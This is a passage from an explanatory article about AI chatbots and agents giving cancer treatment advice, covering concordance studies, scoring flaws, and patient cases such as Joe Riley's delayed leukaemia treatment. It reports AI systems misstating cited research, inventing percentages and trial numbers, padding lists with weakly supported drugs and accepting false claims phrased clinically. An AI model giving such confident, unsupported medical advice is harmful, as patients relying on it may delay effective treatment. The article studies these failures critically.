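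From January to July 2025, the rate of these joint prescriptions was 1.97 times the rate in the same months of 2024, and 2.63 times among people with cancer, according to AJMC (2026). UCLA Health's headline, *Ivermectin prescriptions more than doubled after a celebrity endorsed it*, is therefore true only of joint prescriptions for cancer patients. The overall rate was also low, at about 4 in every 100,000 patients, according to Particle.news' *Study Links Celebrity Podcast Claim to Spike in Off-Label Ivermectin Use*.

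The timing suggests that the podcast caused the increase, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The researchers didn't study chatbots, so the comparison offers no evidence about them. Prescription records omit anyone who bought the drugs online or from a farm shop, so actual use may have risen more than the records show. Fox News notes that the study didn't measure safety. CIDRAP's *Cancer patients seek unproven antiparasitic treatments after actor's podcast appearance* reports the researchers' concern that people might delay or forgo treatment that works, but prescription counts don't show how many did.

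### The cost of replacing or delaying treatment

The clearest figures on the danger of skipping standard treatment come from *Use of Alternative Medicine for Cancer and Its Impact on Survival*, a 2018 study by Skyler Johnson and colleagues at Yale. They used a national cancer database to compare 281 people who had chosen alternative medicine instead of standard treatment with 560 similar people who had standard treatment. All had breast, prostate, lung or colorectal cancer that hadn't spread to distant organs, so many could have been cured. Five years later, 55% of the alternative medicine group were alive, compared with 78% of the others. The alternative medicine group's hazard ratio for death was 2.50 (95% confidence interval 1.88 to 3.27).

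The gap was widest in colorectal cancer, where five-year survival was 33% with alternative medicine and 79% with standard treatment. In breast cancer, the figures were 58% and 87%. In prostate cancer, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, probably because many of these tumours grow slowly and five years is too short to see the harm.

These patients weren't randomly assigned to treatments, and people who refuse surgery may differ from those who accept it in ways that the database doesn't record. The database also doesn't identify the remedies, so the figures don't measure the effect of ivermectin. But some people in the alternative group probably had standard treatment later, which would make the gap look smaller than it was. It is hard to think of a hidden difference between the groups that would explain the gap between 33% and 79%.

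A second analysis by the same team, also from 2018, covered 258 people who used complementary medicine alongside at least some standard treatment. They died at about twice the rate of comparable patients who used no complementary medicine. Many more of them also refused recommended chemotherapy (34%, compared with 3% of the others) and radiotherapy (53%, compared with 2%). After the researchers adjusted for these refusals and for treatment delays, the difference in survival was no longer statistically significant. The main danger therefore seems to be missing or delaying standard treatment. An AI proposal to add an unproven drug to chemotherapy is less worrying than one to replace chemotherapy, provided someone has checked for interactions.

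Delaying surgery to try an unproven drug can also raise a patient's risk of death. *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay* (Hanna et al., 2020) combined 34 studies covering more than a million patients and found that each four-week delay in surgery was associated with a 6% to 8% higher risk of death. The increase was 8% for breast cancer, so a woman who put off her operation for eight weeks to see whether a deworming drug worked would face a risk about 17% higher in relative terms (1.08 × 1.08). For an early cancer with a good outlook, that might mean one or two more deaths in every hundred women, which is still too much risk to accept for a drug with no demonstrated benefit.

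### When standard treatment has run out

None of these survival figures apply to the 76-year-old man whose stomach cancer has grown despite three treatments, because nobody is offering him a cure that he could turn down. If his oncologist has nothing left to suggest, telling him to avoid anything unproven can seem pointless and cruel.

A wide search is more useful to a patient with an incurable tumour than to most patients. An oncologist at a small hospital may not know about a phase 1 trial that opened last month in another state, or about a company that has begun supplying its drug through expanded access. A model can look for both in a few minutes. In an early test by Manuela Benary and colleagues, specialists found some of the models' suggestions for difficult cases useful. Patients with incurable tumours are also entitled to take risks that would be foolish for someone who could be cured.

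He still has something to lose, though. He may have a few months left, and a drug that makes him sick or puts him in hospital would take up some of that time. Private clinics can charge a lot for treatments that don't work. Many trials also require patients to stop other cancer drugs for several weeks before joining, so starting a drug on his own could keep him out of a trial.

That is the main argument for looking at trials and expanded access before unproven treatments. The drug may be just as risky, but doctors monitor him while he takes it. His outcome also becomes evidence for later patients, whereas researchers learned nothing from the 75 people who never answered the second ivermectin survey.

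Phase 1 trials don't reliably help patients either. Dai Chihara and colleagues reviewed phase 1 trials in solid tumours sponsored by the National Cancer Institute between 2000 and 2019. Tumours shrank substantially in about 12% of patients overall and 18% in the most recent years, and 0.7% of patients died from the treatment. A model that proposes a phase 1 trial should give response and death rates like these along with the trial's location.

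The argument also fails for patients who can't use either route. This man spends most of the day in a chair, which would keep him out of most trials, and a company might refuse him expanded access for the same reason. An oncologist could still prescribe something off-label and monitor him much as trial doctors would. If he orders capsules from a website instead, he should at least tell the oncologist, who can check them against his kidney function and other medicines.

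## How often models agree with guidelines, oncologists and tumour boards

Researchers usually test a model's treatment advice by giving it descriptions of real or invented patients and comparing its answers with the recommendations of a guideline, oncologist or tumour board. Concordance is the share of answers that match. If a model and a tumour board choose the same treatment for 14 of 20 patients, concordance is 70%. Published figures run from under 30% to over 80%, partly because some models are better than others and partly because researchers define a match differently.

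### What counts as a match

Guidelines often list several acceptable treatments for the same situation. An oncologist might choose one of them because the patient lives far from a radiotherapy centre. A model that chose another would be counted as disagreeing with the oncologist, although its advice was sound. *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors* tested two models on 65 real cases of a rare tumour of the digestive tract, and gave them current guidelines to use. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with a specialist tumour board in 53.8% of cases. When the researchers also accepted answers that agreed with the guidelines, the figure rose to 63.1%, so the guidelines supported about a fifth of the answers that differed from the board's. For OpenAI's o1, the figure rose only from 76.9% to 80.0%.

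The reference answer may also be wrong, or right only for one hospital. Tumour boards make mistakes, and they tend to recommend what local surgeons can do and local insurers will pay for. Oncologists disagree too, which limits how high a score a model can fairly be expected to reach. If two good oncologists would choose the same treatment for 80% of patients, a model that agrees with one of them 80% of the time would score as well as the other.

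A model with high concordance can still give dangerous advice. Suppose two models each agree with a tumour board on 90 of 100 patients, so both have 90% concordance. The first model's other ten proposals are reasonable alternatives, but the second model's include three drugs that would probably kill the patient. A single answer can have the same problem, since a model may list five treatments of which four are right and the fifth is dangerous.

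### Early results

The best-known early test, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information* (Chen, Kann and colleagues, 2023), asked GPT-3.5 how to treat breast, lung and prostate cancer. It used 104 prompts, made from 26 descriptions of these cancers with four wordings each. The model recommended at least one treatment in 102 answers. All 102 included a treatment that agreed with the NCCN's guidelines, but 35 (34.3%) also included one that didn't. The agreement rate is therefore 100% if an answer needs only one treatment that agrees with the guidelines, and about 66% if every treatment must agree.

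Three oncologists scored each answer, and all three agreed on only 62% of the scores. They mostly disagreed when an answer was vague, for example when it listed several treatments without specifying which to combine. Chen and colleagues thought that even experts would find it hard to spot wrong treatments mixed in with right ones.

For *Leveraging Large Language Models for Decision Support in Personalized Oncology* (2023), Benary, Wang and colleagues invented 10 patients with 59 genetic alterations between them, mostly ones that guidelines didn't cover. An expert at the Charité hospital in Berlin and four models each looked for drugs that might work. Measured against the expert's list, the best single model had an F1 score, which reflects both missed and extra drugs, of only 0.19 out of 1. One model proposed a median of 13 options per patient, compared with the expert's four. Without knowing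 who had written each list, members of the hospital's molecular tumour board preferred the expert's in 37 of 43 responses.

But the board members also found two useful options that only the models had proposed. One was hormone-blocking treatment for a patient with salivary gland cancer. Tumours with this patient's combination of mutations usually carry the receptor that the treatment acts on. The expert hadn't suggested it because the case description included no test for the receptor. Since the models were scored against the expert's list, this suggestion lowered their scores.

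All of these models are long out of date. The next version of ChatGPT did better on the same 10 patients, with an F1 score of 0.26. One of the 17 trial numbers it cited didn't exist, compared with 27 of 85 for the previous version.

### Extra drugs and changing answers

Patients who reach a molecular tumour board have often run out of standard treatments, so the temptation to propose something is strong. *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* (Schmutz, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4 with the board in Augsburg, Germany, on 20 real patients. ChatGPT proposed a median of three drug options per patient, compared with one for the board. The board never recommended a drug on the weakest kinds of evidence, such as laboratory results alone, but ChatGPT sometimes did, most often for patients with few established options. For one patient with glioblastoma, an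 aggressive brain tumour, ChatGPT recommended several drugs while the board recommended none.

The researchers scored each list by dividing the number of correct drug recommendations by the number of correct and incorrect ones plus one. This formula favours long lists. A board that names one correct drug gets 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5, while a model that names three correct drugs and one wrong one gets 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. ChatGPT's median score was 0.67, and the board's was 0.75 from one reviewer and 0.67 from the other. These similar scores don't mean the two sets of advice would be equally safe to follow, because the formula treats a harmless slip and a harmful drug alike. Schmutz and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting errors by severity in future.

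They also asked ChatGPT about each patient three times. Repeating the question added a new class of drug in 18 of the 20 cases and dropped a previously suggested class in five, so a family that asks only once will not see how the suggestions vary.

Consistent answers aren't much reassurance either. ChatGPT was most consistent about a patient with stage IIIC rectal cancer and nine mutations, but it had performed worst on that case, so the researchers chose it for a later retest. ChatGPT had proposed drugs aimed at three of the mutated proteins, while acknowledging that one of the mutations "hasn't been thoroughly studied".

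The retest used newer versions of ChatGPT on four patients. GPT-4o averaged 0.5 in August 2024 and 0.88 a year later. Deep Research, a mode in which the model searches for evidence before answering, averaged 0.80 and recommended no drugs supported only by the weakest evidence. Four patients are too few to show how large the improvement is, but the results suggest that the tendency to pad a list with poorly supported drugs can be reduced.

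### Good averages and wrong treatments

Soft tissue sarcomas are rare cancers of tissues such as muscle and fat, and the order of treatments often matters as much as which ones are chosen. For a large, aggressive tumour, doctors may give chemotherapy or radiotherapy first to make surgery more likely to succeed. In *When AI joins the table*, Dehdab, Afat and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the referral letters of 138 patients whom Tübingen's sarcoma board had discussed in 2024. Two specialists scored its advice against the board's on five points, and the average score was 0.81 out of 1.

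GPT-4o got the order or timing of treatment wrong for 32 of the 138 patients (23%), even though its average score looks reassuring. Its choice of chemotherapy was wrong in 18 (28%) of the 64 cases where the specialists scored it. The overall type of treatment was inappropriate for 16 patients and only partly right for another 34. GPT-4o did best at taking account of earlier treatments and other illnesses, with full marks for 118 patients.

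Each of the five points counted equally towards a patient's score, so an answer whose only mistake was putting surgery before the treatment meant to precede it would get 0.80, almost exactly the average. That mistake matters far more than one unnecessary scan, because a patient can't undo an operation.

The specialists found invented patient details in only two of the answers. In one, GPT-4o assumed that the patient had already had surgery and recommended radiotherapy to follow it. The patient could easily notice that mistake, but not that treatments were recommended in the wrong order.

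### Agents and 72 breast cancer cases

Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed test with newer models in *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*. They used 72 real cases from a private cancer clinic in Curitiba, Brazil, 18 from each of the four stages of breast cancer. Five medical students, supervised by a doctor, summarised each patient's diagnosis, test results and condition. The models saw only these summaries and had to recommend drugs, surgery, radiotherapy and further tests.

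Instead of asking whether each answer matched the oncologist's decision, the researchers scored it against a list of criteria for that patient, with 1,147 criteria in all and a median of 15 per case. Each criterion was worth up to 10 points if it described something desirable, or as little as −10 if it described something the answer shouldn't contain. The score for one case was:

(points for desirable items included − points for undesirable items included) ÷ (points available for all the desirable items)

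The final score was the average across all the cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer can score higher than a safer one. Suppose that an answer about one patient earns 10 points for the right drug, 8 for surgery, 5 for radiotherapy and 4 for a genetic test, and loses 10 for a drug that her weak heart couldn't tolerate. An answer that includes everything, including the dangerous drug, scores (27 − 10) ÷ 27, or 0.63, while an answer with only the right drug and radiotherapy scores 15 ÷ 27, or 0.56.

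Almeida and colleagues tested seven set-ups, from a single model to a team of agents. In the simpler teams, a coordinating agent divided the work among four others, which handled drugs, surgery, radiotherapy and tests. In the most elaborate team, the coordinator chose which agents to create, and a separate agent checked the facts at the end. Except for the best score, the totals below are approximate because they are sums of the paper's separate results for each kind of advice. The researchers limited the tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude because of the cost.

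| Set-up | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Web search | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.57 | – |
| PubMed search | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.56 | – |
| PubMed search and free full papers | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | – | – |
| Four fixed agents | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 | – | – |
| Four fixed agents and a fact-checker | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.58 | – | – |
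| Self-chosen agents and a fact-checker | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Claude Opus 4.8 with the most elaborate set-up scored highest, at 0.594. The model's score when working alone includes a zero for recommending tests, which looks like a mistake, so the gain from the agents is uncertain. Web search raised the scores of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash by about 0.04 or 0.05, made almost no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and slightly lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the oldest model. The best score had a margin of error of about 0.025, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

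Tools have helped much more in other tests. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, GPT-4's accuracy on 20 realistic cancer cases rose from 30.3% to 87.2% when it could use specialised tools. But some of those tools analysed scans and microscope slides, so they probably gave GPT-4 facts about the patient that were otherwise unavailable to it. In the Brazilian test, the summary already contained the important facts, and the tools could add only published evidence.

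Average scores across models and set-ups were highest for stage I cancers (0.545) and lowest for stage III (0.441). Stage III patients often need drugs, surgery and radiotherapy in a planned order, and GPT-4o was also weak at sequencing treatments for sarcoma.

### Seventy-five errors in ten answers

An oncologist then checked every claim in 10 of the answers and found 75 errors. All 10 answers came from Gemini 3.5 Flash with the most elaborate set-up, one of the best-scoring combinations, and the set-up's fact-checking agent had already reviewed them.

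| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Right recommendation, wrong reason | 17 |
| Wrong or imprecise recommendation | 15 |
| Real source that didn't support the claim | 12 |
| Important recommendation missing | 12 |
| More confidence than the evidence or case details justified | 8 |
| Right recommendation, incomplete reason | 5 |
| Claim that was once true but is now outdated | 4 |
| Source that didn't exist | 2 |

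Twenty-seven of the errors were wrong or missing recommendations, nearly three per answer. Another 22 were in the reasoning behind correct advice. These would harm this patient less, but a doctor who learned the wrong reason might apply it to the next patient. Only two errors involved invented sources, so checking only that each reference exists would have caught very few of the errors.

The review took 15 hours and 45 minutes, or about an hour and a half per answer, and the hardest case took two and a half hours. In Augsburg, oncologists took a median of 35 minutes to research a case and write recommendations themselves, while ChatGPT took 15 minutes. The two groups of patients were different, and checking every claim for research purposes takes longer than an ordinary review. Even so, properly checking a model's work can easily use up the time it saves.

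The score of 0.594 is harder to interpret than the list of errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models under test, wrote the criteria after seeing the clinic's real decisions. A model also judged whether each answer met them. Nobody has compared the criteria with ones written by doctors, and they were based on decisions from a single clinic. A model could lose points for a sound treatment that the clinic doesn't use, so the score doesn't mean that 40% of the advice was bad.

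The error count avoids most of these problems, but it depends on one oncologist's judgement of 10 answers from one model. The oncologist also didn't grade the errors by how much harm they could do, so most of the 15 wrong recommendations may have been minor, or several may have been dangerous.

### What models leave out

A missing recommendation is harder for a patient to notice than a wrong one, because there is nothing to check. Zhang and colleagues counted missing and wrong recommendations separately when they tested 30 models on the records of people with nasopharyngeal cancer. They divided each patient's care into six phases, from the first tests to follow-up, and for each phase gave the models only the information available at that point.

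When the models planned treatment, they got 3.2% of the required decisions wrong but left out 19.3%. For example, they might recommend radiotherapy but omit the chemotherapy that should accompany it. When they chose the first tests, they left out a third of what was needed, often including hepatitis B screening or a hearing test before treatment. They almost always staged the cancer, but 48.2% of their staging decisions were wrong, which could lead to treatment that is too weak or too harsh.

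These figures pool all 30 models, many of them small. GPT-5.1 left out only 0.8% of treatment decisions, so omissions aren't inevitable. It still got 29.4% of staging decisions wrong.

Good average scores hid safety problems here too. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the better small models, averaged 95 out of 100 for following safety requirements when planning treatment, but it broke at least one requirement in 26.6% of cases. Its average was still high because each case had several requirements, most of them easy to meet. The typical model broke at least one requirement in 37.6% of cases.

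A model did the scoring, but in a sample it agreed with doctors on 80% of ratings, close to the 84% agreement among doctors. The researchers deliberately included unusual situations, so the error rates would probably differ in an ordinary clinic. The paper also has no scores for doctors to compare with the models' scores, and a tired doctor working from the same records would surely leave some things out too.

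### Survival in the Korean liver cancer study

Concordance can't show whether the model or the doctor was right when they disagree. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, also looked at how long patients lived, using a national registry of 13,614 Koreans diagnosed with the most common form of liver cancer between 2008 and 2020. They gave ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 each patient's registry data and the guidelines in force at diagnosis, and asked each model to choose one treatment per patient. ChatGPT's choice matched the treatment the patient had received in 31.1% of cases, Gemini's in 32.7% and Claude's in 26.8%.

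The researchers then compared the survival of patients whose treatment matched the model's choice with that of the other patients. ChatGPT's results were typical.

| Stage | Patients | Treatment matched ChatGPT's choice | Hazard ratio for death if matched (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (early) | 4,064 | 28% | 0.74 (0.67 to 0.83) |
| B (intermediate) | 5,265 | 39% | 1.01 (0.94 to 1.08) |
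| C (advanced) | 4,285 | 24% | 1.65 (1.52 to 1.79) |

No patient was treated on a model's advice, and doctors chose treatments based on factors that also affect survival. The figures therefore don't show that patients should follow ChatGPT's advice in early liver cancer or ignore it in advanced disease.

In early disease, ChatGPT often chose surgery. For 843 people, it chose surgery but doctors had given chemoembolisation, which delivers chemotherapy to the tumour and blocks its blood supply. Patients whose treatment differed from ChatGPT's choice were older on average (63.5 years, compared with 60.1) and had poorer liver function. Surgeons remove part of the liver only if the rest can cope, so they tend to operate on healthier patients.

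Suppose ChatGPT recommends surgery for 100 people with early liver cancer. Surgeons operate on the 50 with strong livers, and 40 of those patients are alive five years later. The other 50 have weak livers and get a gentler treatment, and 25 of them are alive after five years. Five-year survival is 80% among patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's advice and 50% among the others. This makes the advice look excellent, even though some of the patients with weak livers might have died of liver failure if surgeons had operated on them too.

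In advanced disease, the same problem makes ChatGPT's advice look bad. ChatGPT tended to recommend drugs or supportive care, while doctors often gave chemoembolisation to patients whose livers still worked well and whose cancer hadn't spread far. Among patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's recommendation, 62.4% had cancer outside the liver, compared with 23.7% of the others. The matched patients would probably have died sooner whatever treatment they had. The doctors' choices may also have helped the others live longer, but the registry data don't show how much each factor contributed.

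Yang and colleagues adjusted for the differences that the registry recorded, and the pattern remained. The registry doesn't include the tumour's exact position, whether a surgeon could safely reach it or what the patient wanted, so no adjustment could account for these. The researchers attribute the survival differences to differences between patients rather than to the quality of the models' advice. Finding out whether the advice was better would require randomly assigning patients to doctors who see it or doctors who don't.

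The low match rates also need careful interpretation because the models had no scans, and the registry recorded the treatment patients received, which may differ from the one their doctors first recommended. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, which covers 100 patients at one hospital, reports substantial agreement between models and the tumour board's recommendations, though some models did much better than others.

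### When models match or beat oncologists

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for breast cancer treatment planning*, used the records of 213 women treated for breast cancer at a hospital in Inner Mongolia between 2022 and 2024. They had DeepSeek V3.1 and ChatGPT-5 each write a treatment plan for every patient. Web search was off, so the models relied on their training and the patient's details. Three oncologists with more than 15 years' experience then rated the models' plans and the doctors' actual plan from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which.

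DeepSeek's plans scored an average of 4.91, ChatGPT's 4.65 and the oncologists' 3.82. Both models' plans outscored the oncologists' at every disease stage, including stage IV, where treatment is least standardised.

Yet only 23% of ChatGPT's plans and 24% of DeepSeek's were at least 60% similar to the oncologist's actual plans, while the two models' plans were that similar to each other in 74% of cases. Both models would have scored poorly if Li and colleagues had used the hospital's plans as the correct answers. In some of the disagreements in the Brazilian and Korean studies, the model's choice may likewise have been as good as the doctor's, or better.

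The comparison favours the models in several ways. The reviewers judged every plan by 2025 guidelines, although the women had started treatment up to three years earlier, when some of the recommended drugs may not have been available. They also gave credit for supportive care and warnings about risks. The researchers had asked the models to include precautions, but an oncologist may not write them in a patient's record. The real plans also had to suit what each woman could afford and was willing to accept, which the models didn't need to consider.

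The result is still good evidence that current models can write breast cancer plans that experienced oncologists consider close to ideal on paper, but it doesn't show that the women would have lived longer on those plans. The study also excluded patients who spent more than half the day in bed or a chair, who are among those least likely to be suited to a standard plan.

*AI-Generated Treatment Recommendations in Newly Diagnosed Lung Cancer* describes a smaller test in which advice from four models was rated about as appropriate as the treatment patients had actually received. No recommendation scored below the midpoint of the scale. But the test included only 27 cases and nearly all the scores were high, so the researchers warn that it could have missed a real difference.

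The highest agreement in a large group of real patients comes from HemaGuide, a purpose-built system for blood cancers that Zoller, Kalz and colleagues (2026) developed and describe in *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*. It sorts each case by difficulty, then draws on guidelines rewritten as flow charts, more than 2,000 past tumour board discussions, or a set of tools for interpreting mutations. It agreed with the tumour board on 81.8% of 555 patients from a second hospital. The researchers then ran it for a month alongside the board's normal work, without letting it influence care, and it agreed on 82.8% of 64 consecutive, unselected patients. Across all the tests, they found invented information in two of 664 cases.

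In a simulation, junior doctors using HemaGuide agreed with the board almost as often as senior doctors did, and sometimes more often than seniors working in their own speciality. This could help small hospitals where one or two doctors treat every kind of blood cancer.

HemaGuide learned from tumour boards, so it may reproduce their habits, including bad ones. Its good result at a second hospital suggests it didn't just memorise local preferences. In the month-long test, its recommendations differed from the board's for 11 of the 64 patients. A blinded review like the one in Inner Mongolia would be needed to determine which recommendations were right.

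Most of HemaGuide's success came from what the researchers built around the model. They tested 15 cases, adding the parts of the system step by step. The model alone agreed with the tumour board on none, and the full system agreed on 13. The flow charts were enough for all five cases that guidelines covered, but the harder ones also needed the past cases, the literature or the mutation tools. A stronger model would probably have agreed with the board on some of the 15 unaided. Still, a patient who pastes a scan report into an ordinary chatbot doesn't get the flow charts or the 2,000 earlier cases, and shouldn't expect its answer to agree with a tumour board four times out of five.

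## How patients use AI treatment reports

Concordance tests assess the model's answer, but not whether a patient believes it, whom they show it to or whether they act on it. One case is unusually well documented because the patient's son wrote about it and a newspaper interviewed the doctors.

### Joe Riley's leukaemia

Joe Riley was a retired neuroscientist in Seattle. A chronic illness that doctors never explained had ended his research career in his thirties and left him sceptical of medicine. He talked to AI tools constantly and especially liked Perplexity, an AI search engine that writes answers with citations. In 2024, doctors diagnosed him with early lung cancer, kidney disease and chronic lymphocytic leukaemia (CLL), a cancer of white blood cells that often grows slowly.

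Radiation dealt with Riley's lung cancer, but his leukaemia began to cause chills, muscle pain and exhaustion. In August 2024 his oncologist, Eddie Marzbani of the Fred Hutch Cancer Center, told him it was time to treat the leukaemia, according to The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Marzbani recommended combining venetoclax, which blocks a protein that keeps leukaemia cells alive, with obinutuzumab, an antibody that helps the immune system destroy them. Riley wanted to think about it.

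By their next meeting, Riley had decided he had Richter's transformation, a rare complication in which CLL turns into a much more aggressive cancer. He also believed the recommended drugs would make it worse. Marzbani found no sign of it in Riley's symptoms, blood tests or CT scans. Riley's son Ben writes in *The role of AI in the death of my father* (2026) that his father believed it "because that's what Perplexity AI told him". Riley sent Marzbani a Perplexity report to support his decision, but let his family think treatment wasn't urgent.

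In the summer of 2025, Ben, who writes a newsletter about the limits of generative AI, learned from his father Joe's online medical record that Marzbani had warned "the window of treatment may close the longer he postpones". In July, Ben phoned Joe and asked him to let Marzbani speak to the family. Joe refused, and Ben shouted at him for trusting a report that could be full of hallucinations. Joe then texted him one of the papers Perplexity had cited, with the comment "Here is the 'hallucination'".

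Ben emailed the report to two researchers whose work it cited. Both replied within hours, urging his father to listen to his oncologist. One of them, David Bond, thought the cited studies were only loosely related to the claims and that some of the percentages were made up. He didn't recognise his own research in the report's summary of it. Ben told his father what the researchers had said, but his father resisted their advice for several more months.

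By Ben's account, Joe started the drugs only when his health was failing, about a year after Marzbani first recommended them. His white blood cell count fell immediately, but the pain continued, and after a few infusions he felt so frail that he asked for a break. He died in December 2025, and CLL was one of the official causes of death.

A Perplexity spokesperson told the newspaper that the company was "deeply saddened by Mr Riley's loss" and remained committed to improving accuracy. Neither remark addresses the errors Bond described.

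"I don't think AI killed my father," Ben writes. His father was afraid of hospitals, and Ben thinks he might well have found other research to justify refusing treatment. It's also impossible to know how long his father, who had lung cancer and kidney disease, would have lived if he had started the drugs in 2024. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1426* (2026) also lists the case, but it relies entirely on Ben's essay, so it isn't independent confirmation.

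### Why reading the papers didn't help

Riley followed the usual advice for using AI. He knew that the tools made mistakes, so he often read the papers they cited and tried to confirm that the papers supported the answers. He had also published about 50 research articles, which made him far better prepared than most patients.

Riley was convinced that his leukaemia had undergone Richter's transformation and that people with this condition shouldn't take venetoclax and obinutuzumab. Reading papers could help him test only the second claim. Doctors check for transformation with examinations, scans and usually a biopsy, and Marzbani had done enough tests to see no reason to suspect it.

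The second part was also wrong. Both researchers told Ben that Perplexity had misstated their study's conclusion. A scientist from another field could easily miss this kind of error. Suppose a paper reports that most of the patients who developed Richter's transformation while taking venetoclax died within a year. Someone already worried about the drug could read this as evidence that it is dangerous. A leukaemia specialist would ask how many patients took venetoclax without their disease transforming, and whether several other treatments had already failed in those who did badly. The first reader would see no sign of a mistake, because the paper is real and the figure is correct.

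Citations like this aren't rare, and an oncologist found several in the breast cancer answers from Brazil. Riley had a better chance of catching the percentages that Bond thought were invented, because anyone can search a paper for a number. But Riley found the rest of the report convincing, so he might have dismissed a missing number as a small slip.

### What happens when people consult a model

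In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK to test how well people without medical training use LLMs for medical advice. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best response to each from five options, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

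Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of the scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, usually an internet search. Participants then chose one of the five responses and named the conditions they had considered.

When tested alone with the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right response about as often but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the people using models named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

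The conversations show where the models' knowledge got lost.

| Share that included a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Some of the loss came from incomplete messages. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message left out important information. People added some of it later in seven of those 16, sometimes in response to a question from the model.

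The larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. People's final lists were correct 38.7% of the time, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others steered the model away from its mistakes, and one held back a symptom to test the model's answer.

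Bean and colleagues didn't test cancer treatment choices. They paid participants £2.25 to play patients, and someone with cancer would probably try much harder and know far more about their own case. The study used models from 2024. Current models are much more capable, but the researchers doubt that higher scores on medical tests will necessarily lead to better decisions by the people using them. When the researchers had models play the patients instead, the simulated patients did better than the human participants, so developers can't easily use simulations to find out whether a new model helps people make better decisions.

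Even so, the experiment is a good reason to be careful with concordance figures. In the tests on breast cancer and sarcoma, the models worked from summaries or referral letters written by people with medical training. Patients who describe their own cases may get worse answers from the same models. Connecting a chatbot to the patient's medical record could fix much of that, but it wouldn't help the patient choose between three suggested drugs when only one is suitable.

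### Leading questions

Several participants mainly asked questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to discuss. A cancer patient can easily do the same. A patient who asks "Is venetoclax dangerous in Richter's transformation?" is assuming they have Richter's transformation. A model searching for an answer will find papers about people who do have it, and can accurately summarise research that has nothing to do with the patient. "What tests would show whether my leukaemia has transformed, and have I had them?" would be a much safer question. Neither Ben's essay nor the newspaper article includes his father's questions, so we don't know whether their wording contributed to the answers he got.

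Small differences in wording can also change the advice when the user isn't steering the model toward an answer. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

Models may accept a false claim more readily when it is written in formal clinical language. Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support* describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts containing medical misinformation. The models accepted false claims about 9% of the time when the wording was casual, as in a Reddit post, but 46% of the time when it was formal and clinical, as in a hospital discharge note recommending daily cold milk for a bleeding oesophagus. Mahmud Omar, one of the researchers, thinks models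 have learned to treat clinical language as a sign of authority.

It's reasonable for a model to give more weight to a hospital note than to a Reddit post, because hospital notes are usually more reliable. But well-informed patients may have picked up enough technical vocabulary to make a mistaken belief about their cancer sound like a doctor's conclusion, and the model could then give that belief too much weight.

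### Patients whom AI seems to have helped

Joel Granoff is a healthcare consultant and former technology executive in Texas. In 2024 his level of PSA, a protein that can rise with prostate cancer, went up, and an MRI showed a suspicious area. A biopsy didn't confirm cancer, so his doctor suggested watching and waiting. Granoff told Flinn that this "just didn't sit right". He gave ChatGPT the scans, the reports and a chart of where the biopsy needles had gone, and asked for an assessment. ChatGPT's answer was that the biopsy had missed the suspicious area.

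A urologist can check that claim by comparing the chart with the MRI scan, and can take another sample from the right place if the needles missed. Granoff's doubts seem to have been justified, since he now has prostate cancer and the article presents his case as a missed diagnosis. ChatGPT was also answering a much narrower question than Riley's, and it had the relevant records. A wrong answer would probably have led to a second opinion or an unnecessary biopsy. A biopsy is unpleasant and carries some risk of infection, but it is much less serious than going without treatment for a year.

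Steve Brown's case is closer to Riley's because it concerned which drugs to take. Brown, a technology entrepreneur, has AL amyloidosis, a disease related to multiple myeloma in which abnormal proteins damage the organs. In The ASCO Post's *I Used AI to Supplement My Oncology Care*, he writes that progress stalled after a month of the standard four-drug treatment. AI agents he had built found that chromosomes 11 and 14 had swapped material in his abnormal cells. Such cells can be very sensitive to venetoclax, the drug Riley was avoiding. The agents suggested that he ask his oncologist about combining it off-label with daratumumab, which he was already taking.

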